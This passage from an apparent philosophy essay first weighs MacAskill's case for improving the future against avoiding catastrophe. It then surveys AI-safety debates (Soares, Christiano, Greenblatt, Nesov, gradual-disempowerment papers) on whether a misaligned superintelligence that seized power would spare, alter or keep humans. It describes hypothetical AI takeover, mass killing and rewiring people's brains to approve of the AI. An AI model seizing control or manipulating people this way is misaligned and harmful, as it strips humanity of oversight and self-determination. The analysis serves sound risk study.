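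How bad a normative extinction would be also depends on one's view of ordinary extinction. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) divides these views into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for instance because people die in pain. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what the world loses afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity not to exist.

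Someone with an equivalence view might see nothing bad in everyone freely choosing not to have children, but still object strongly to the last settlement because its people suffer under the rules. A further-loss theorist who mainly values art, science and justice might think the settlement nearly as bad as extinction, since most of what she hoped for would be lost either way. Frick would probably think it less bad than that, as long as people there kept the abilities he lists and could use some of them.

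### MacAskill's sum

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill thinks that people who want a good future have concentrated too much on avoiding catastrophe. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, divides the task into Surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction, and Flourishing, which means improving the future that people get if they avoid them. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) turns this into a formula:

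expected value of the future = chance of Surviving × value of the future if we survive

The value scale runs from 0 (life from Earth goes extinct) to 1 (the best future people could feasibly reach). Like the restoration sum, the formula multiplies a chance by a value, but it covers the whole long-term future instead of one people's recovery.

MacAskill suggests that the chance of Surviving this century is above 80%, and that the future, if we survive, would have less than 10% of the best feasible value. At exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to only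 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

Other estimates give very different ratios.

| Chance of Surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

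MacAskill's "Surviving" already excludes survival that is nearly worthless, so these figures are not a mathematical version of the objection, with bare survival worth 2 points and everything else worth 72. He counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment as failures to survive. In the detailed model, Surviving means that nothing has happened to make it practically certain that the future's value will lie within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If the last settlement's rules could never change, its future would almost certainly fall within that range, so it would not count as Surviving in this model, even with ten thousand people alive.

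The line is also relative to an enormous scale. MacAskill thinks the best feasible futures may be so good that the gap between today's world and an ordinary person's idea of utopia is very small by comparison. A small, happy society that lasted forever might then score close to zero. Its members would still have friends, music and children, and their lives would be as good for them as they seemed. A score near zero in this model means that almost all of the possible value is missing, not that there is no value, as the strong reading claims.

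Forethought adds that saving the world may be worth less than the first calculation suggests, because a world that needs saving is probably in a bad way. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the future is worth 10%, as before. But if someone has just prevented a catastrophe, the world is 95% likely to be badly run, and the saved future is worth only 1.9% on average.

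### Can anyone improve the distant future?

The figures of 2 and 72 compare what people would gain by solving each problem completely, but do not measure how much progress anyone can make on either. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and gives it as his reason for claiming only that Flourishing is about as important as Surviving. Forethought agrees that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it "probably fails here".

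Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that work on improving the distant future is tractable. Most people badly want not to die, so warnings about a pandemic may persuade them to pay for protection, but far fewer care how well people will live in ten thousand years. A single country or company can stockpile masks, but many ways of improving the distant future need international agreements. The work might also take too long to be useful. Forethought roughly guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on Surviving, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two factors approximately cancel out. It is more hopeful about the long run, because work on the dangers of AI also looked hopeless at first.

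These guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the conclusion depends on them. Suppose someone accepts that Flourishing is 36 times larger in scale, but thinks it is 1,000 times less tractable and only 10 times more neglected. She would conclude that work on Surviving does almost three times as much good for the same effort.

An earlier paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), criticizes the usual assumption in sums of this kind that the risk of extinction will fall sharply after the present century. If the risk instead stays at 20% in every century, and each century people survive is worth the same, the expected number of further centuries is only four. Removing all the risk in this century would raise it to five, a gain of one century's worth of value rather than millions. This need not change the comparison between Surviving and Flourishing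 much, because Forethought treats the chance of surviving later centuries as the same whatever people do now. But there would be much less future for either to improve.

People who reject the single scale object for a different reason. Trisel sees no reason to care how long humanity lasts, and Frick values humanity as something to conserve, not increase. Neither would call a thriving world of ten billion a failure just because a far larger civilisation would have scored higher. MacAskill says that his argument does not require people always to maximise the good, and that duties to people now alive also count. How much those duties count still matters in practice. Finneron-Burns points out that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual people, because a generation could extend humanity's future by accepting a much worse life for itself. She is unsure whether the value of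 humanity could ever outweigh that much suffering.

MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and people can still choose among many possible futures. He prefers this to planning for a particular ideal society because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like. The last settlement is not a viatopia, even when everyone in it is content, because the residents cannot change the rules.

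## Would people kept alive by a more powerful AI have been preserved?

The residents can hope to persuade, outnumber or outlive the facility's human staff. The residents could hardly hope to do that with an AI far more capable than people. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether an AI that seized power would leave people alive, and part of their disagreement is about what would count as being left alive.

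The usual scenario is a takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Researchers disagree about how likely a takeover is, but this section is about what would happen to people afterward.

### Why slight concern might be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an AI with no concern for people would kill them, even if it had nothing against them. It could use the energy in living things, and if it enclosed the sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans, might also build a rival to it. Soares compared people with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them.

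Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the post that Soares should ask how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thought the main drawback of sparing people would be a delay, probably of about a month, because the AI would have to build up its industry slowly enough to keep the Earth habitable.

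A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than that on the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI that cared about people enough to spend even a trillionth of its resources on them would have enough reason to spare them.

He still thought a takeover could kill billions of people, and put the chance nearer to 50% than to 99%. AIs fighting each other might need every resource they could get, and a fairly weak AI might have to kill people to win. An AI might also have a use for the Earth that left no room for people.

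### What the concern would be for

A powerful AI might not preserve something even if doing so took little of its resources. A reader commenting on Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) repeats Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that leaving the Earth its sunlight would be about as small a sacrifice for a superintelligence as a few dollars are for a billionaire. Billionaires do not usually give that money to anyone who wants it. But the reader also mentions that Jeff Bezos had Apollo 11 engines raised from the seabed for the Smithsonian. Very rich people do pay to preserve things, but they choose which things and in what condition.

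Soares gave Christiano a similar answer. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like human beings, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he would not count as sparing anyone. In another exchange with Christiano, he described several ways an AI could "satisfy" people's preferences and leave them badly off. It might grant everyone's wishes, with the result that only the most careful people survived and stayed well. It might also offer people a series of changes that they accepted one by one, ending in a state they would have rejected at the start.

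Christiano replied that people who find that their help is unwelcome usually try something else. He argued that if humans met a weaker species that could talk, they would ask it what it wanted, and could leave it alone if they were still unsure. Soares was partly persuaded, and came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people and warp them.

Christiano's reply works well for anything people would plainly refuse, such as being killed, but less well for the series of small changes, because nobody objects to any one of them. The small share of resources needed to spare people is also a reason for worry. If a trillionth of an AI's resources is enough to keep people alive, it is probably also enough to alter them, or to keep them for some purpose they would hate. So what an AI cares about in people may matter more than how much it cares.

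### Greenblatt's guesses

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and doubted that moderate changes to the figures should affect what anyone does.

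He considered three ways in which people might die.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| The AI wants to kill people or drastically change them | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

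The first row depends on Christiano's argument. Greenblatt thought there was about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because others, such as aliens it met later, would give it something in return. But he thought that even if the AI had such a motive, there was about a 20% chance that it would not be enough. The AI might be in a hurry, or several AIs might be racing to expand. An AI might also never get round to something so unimportant to it, as often happens in human organisations. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

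The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expected about 35% of people to die, so the average share of deaths is about half.

A reader's comment under the notes accepts much of this reasoning but puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. The commenter puts the chance that training would make an AI care at only about 1%, because developers who had managed to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. If 15% replaced Greenblatt's 85% and nothing else changed, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough would fall from about 70% to 12%. The commenter also thinks that an AI whose goals did involve people would be far more likely to run crude simulations of them praising its work all day, which would be an extreme case of form without substance.

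Another reply to Greenblatt is that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. People would fight back as the oceans boiled, and an AI that defeated them would then have a reason to kill the survivors. Very few deaths and complete extinction might therefore each be more likely than the death of half the population.

Neither side has any cases to learn from, so the estimates are useful mainly for showing where people disagree. They disagree most about whether training leaves an AI with any concern for people.

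### Who counts as dead

Greenblatt counts physically healthy people as dead if an AI has changed them without their informed consent, either so drastically that they have wildly different preferences or in a way they would consider as bad as death. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brains so that they strongly approve of it. He thinks such outcomes are unlikely, so they add little to his total.

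Like the objection, this definition separates biological preservation from the preservation of people. It is narrower, though, because it concerns changes to the person, such as the rewired woman's loss of her character, and not the loss of her surroundings. The baker in the facility has lost her oven, her customers and her town but kept her character. Greenblatt would rightly count her as a survivor, since she is still there and can miss what she lost.

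His definition also does not cover people who were never any different. Suppose an AI let everyone live out their lives and then raised their grandchildren to want only what it provided, much as technicians condition children in *Brave New World*. Nobody would count as having died under his definition. We therefore cannot tell from a death toll whether human life has kept what made it valuable.

### The Earth, a shelter or a copy

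An AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might look for the way that requires the fewest resources. Greenblatt ranks three ways by how much they require. The third uses uploads, which are digital copies of people's minds running on computers.

| What the AI keeps | Share of its long-run resources | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth in good condition | Probably less than a billionth | Control over the future |
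| People in a shelter while industry destroys the biosphere | Less than that | Also land, wildlife, and every place they knew |
| Uploads only | Perhaps a trillionth, or less | Also their bodies |

The options that use the fewest resources drop the most conditions, because surroundings and bodies take the most resources to maintain. Rivers and forests take up space that the AI could use for industry, and a shelter needs air, food and heat that a computer does not. People in the shelter would be in a worse position than the Crow, who kept part of their land. Even if the people in the shelter regained power, they could not return to a valley that no longer existed.

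Company and customs, on the other hand, would require almost no extra resources. Ten thousand people in a shelter need the same amount of food whether or not they hold festivals. An AI that cared only about saving resources would have no reason to forbid them to teach their language, so a shelter that used few resources could be a much better place to live than the facility. But an AI worried about a rival might forbid science and engineering. It might also watch everyone closely, as Soares's point about a second superintelligence suggests.

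Philosophers disagree more sharply about uploads. If a person is a living organism, as Finnis and Grisez hold, an upload is someone or something else, and the original person is dead. If a person is a mind, she might survive uploading and even get her surroundings back in simulated form, where she could meet any friends who had been uploaded too. Greenblatt avoids choosing between these views by counting uploading as death unless the person consents to it or would accept it on reflection.

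A commenter on Nesov's essay describes a method that would take even fewer resources. A superintelligence could let everyone die, keep some genetic data and an archive of the internet, and restart humanity when convenient. AIs pretending to be human would bring up the first generation. The commenter grants that this kills everyone now alive, but says it would preserve "the future of humanity". The children would be real human beings, and might eventually build a good society. But their parents would be like the actor in the single apartments, and the children would learn their customs from an archive without meeting anyone who had lived by them.

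Keeping people as uploads instead of preserving the Earth would save an AI very little. If Greenblatt's estimates are right, any AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to people could preserve the whole Earth. It would settle for uploads to save resources only if it cared less than that, or if it were in a great hurry. He gives about a 30% chance that an AI's concern for people would exceed a thousandth of its priorities, which is a million times the share needed to preserve the Earth. An AI that cared that much could still harm people if it had its own ideas about what they should be like.

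### Keepers who improve what they keep

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to have a drive to protect humanity as conservationists protect wildlife, a hope they address in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any such drive would be as selective as the human one. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public notice.

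People might also want to change what they preserved. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. Someone with the technology might keep the flies but make the larvae numb their hosts, or feed on plants instead. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could find some human states of mind just as abhorrent. It might then breed humans with "music or loneliness edited out of them", or make stranger changes that nobody can predict.

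Anyone who had music would plainly be worse off without it, although people born without it would never miss it. Losing loneliness is harder to judge. It would spare people a great deal of pain and perhaps some early deaths. But loneliness also makes people look for company, and someone who never felt it might not notice that her sister had stopped visiting.

One weakness of the comparison with flies is that larvae harm other animals and cannot discuss the matter, whereas lonely people mostly suffer themselves and can say whether they want a cure. A considerate keeper would ask them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that asking is another human habit that an AI might not share. They are right that something can be preserved without being asked, as the condor AC-9 was.

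### An ant hill nobody may change

A keeper might instead change too little. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this through a series of imaginary memoirs by people who serve ants. The ants represent humanity, and the people represent a superintelligent AI. Conitzer assumes the ants have succeeded in giving their servants instructions, so his cases are about an AI that does roughly what people told it to do.

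In the first memoir, people serve the ants by building bridges and spearing anteaters, but they never develop science. When disease strikes the colonies, the people don't know how to help. Here the servants are the ones stuck at an early stage, and the ants die because of it.

The sixth memoir is closer to preservation. People have covered Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. They treat the Ant Hill as sacred and change nothing about it. This protects the ants' way of life but also keeps them on Earth, unaware of what a planet is. Conitzer suggests that the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even if they had to build their hills slightly differently.

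Waldron's complaint about protecting cultures from change applies here on a much larger scale. The ants have their company, their work and their surroundings, so they fully satisfy step 1 of the objection. But the list of supporting conditions omits the chance to alter them, which human beings in the ants' place would have lost. The Crow took up farming and the displaced persons moved to Chicago partly by their own choice. A keeper that held human life as it was in 2026 would have preserved its substance for the time being but taken away that choice.

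Conitzer's last memoir describes the opposite fault. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood physics, and accelerates some of them to nearly the speed of light. The members mean well and know far more than the ants, but the ants cannot understand the question. Conitzer doubts that it has an answer, since ants able to consider it would be a different sort of creature. Christiano's advice to ask is more promising for people than for ants, because people could tell a keeper much more, but it works only for choices people can understand.

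### Living as a well-kept pet

Some writers think being an AI's pet would not be so bad. They point out that most people spent their first years in the care of someone far more powerful, and that many adults who depend on others lead valuable lives. They also think being a happy pet is better than being dead. That last claim is hard to dispute, and it is enough to refute the strong reading.

Nesov makes the best case for this view in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He thinks humanity may well survive in comfort, but with a tiny share of the universe and no way to get more. He argues that farm animals suffer because people extract something from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour or flesh. If it kept people at all, it could look after them as well as the resources it set aside for them allowed. He says it could even leave them problems to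 solve for themselves, and that it need not interfere with their decisions, just as physics governs everything people do without coercing them.

On this account, the only serious loss is room to grow. That loss would be a failure to survive under MacAskill's model, but it might matter little to an individual. A nurse with one vote among a hundred million already has almost no influence over the course of civilisation, and her life is no worse for it. If she kept her patients, her friends and her choir, she would be doing well according to most theories of well-being.

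The comparison with childhood offers limited reassurance, because good parents raise children to manage without them. A pet depends on its owner's continued goodwill. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if a master could harm them at will, however kindly the master behaves. People with no power could not correct an AI whose concern for them faded. One of Nesov's readers made a related objection, that "we don't get to choose what existence means". The AI would decide whether humanity got a planet or some storage space for brain scans.

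### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government. People influence these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions cannot run without them. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and work has reasons to educate them and listen to their complaints. It would have fewer such reasons if machines produced the wealth and did the administration.

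Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence relative to AI but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. They compare people who have lost their influence with cattle, which farmers also keep fed and housed. Nesov thinks people would be safer than cattle because nobody would have any use for them, while Kulveit and colleagues think this is why people are in danger. Both could be right, because an institution that doesn't need people gains nothing from exploiting them or from looking after them. What happens to them depends, as it would after a takeover, on whether anything powerful cares about them.

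| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| How people lose power | An AI seizes it | Companies, states and individuals hand it over in small steps |
| Immediate danger | Mass death | Little at first |
| Supporting conditions that go first | Perhaps the Earth itself | Needed work and effective public life |
| Chance to object | Brief | Long, but no single step seems worth fighting over |

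Public life could keep its outward form. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and keep bypassing it until people lose the expertise to challenge a decision. People still have votes and formal authority, but their votes no longer affect much. A citizen who votes in such a country is like the baker whose fifty loaves the staff secretly throw away. This supports the moderate reading, but only for political life, because the citizen's marriage, friendships and religion could be as real as before.

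*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity could lose the capacity to set goals as well as to achieve them. After several generations of leaving decisions to machines, people might not want anything in particular. In that respect they might be worse off than the facility's first residents, who know exactly what they would do if the doors opened. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI assistants today, distinguishes disempowerment in a particular situation from this permanent, structural kind. It predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AIs, and only later with AIs acting alone. The first people to lose out would therefore lose to other people working with AIs, which may make the general trend harder to see.

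People can hand over tasks to AI without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it, and they allow that this could happen "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". A country that lets AI run its hospitals is not permanently disempowered if it can still replace the system or change its instructions. This fits the conditional reading and suggests asking at each step whether people could still undo it.

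Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let the process go so far. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when in practice people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause greater upheaval than the AI itself, and calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

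This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but it is less relevant to how badly off people would be if resistance failed. The unemployed of Marienthal withdrew from politics, although people with a comfortable income might have more energy for it. Ordinary people have also drawn much of their power from being able to stop work. A strike is effective only while somebody needs the strikers, so people who wanted to keep their influence would have to act before AI could replace them.
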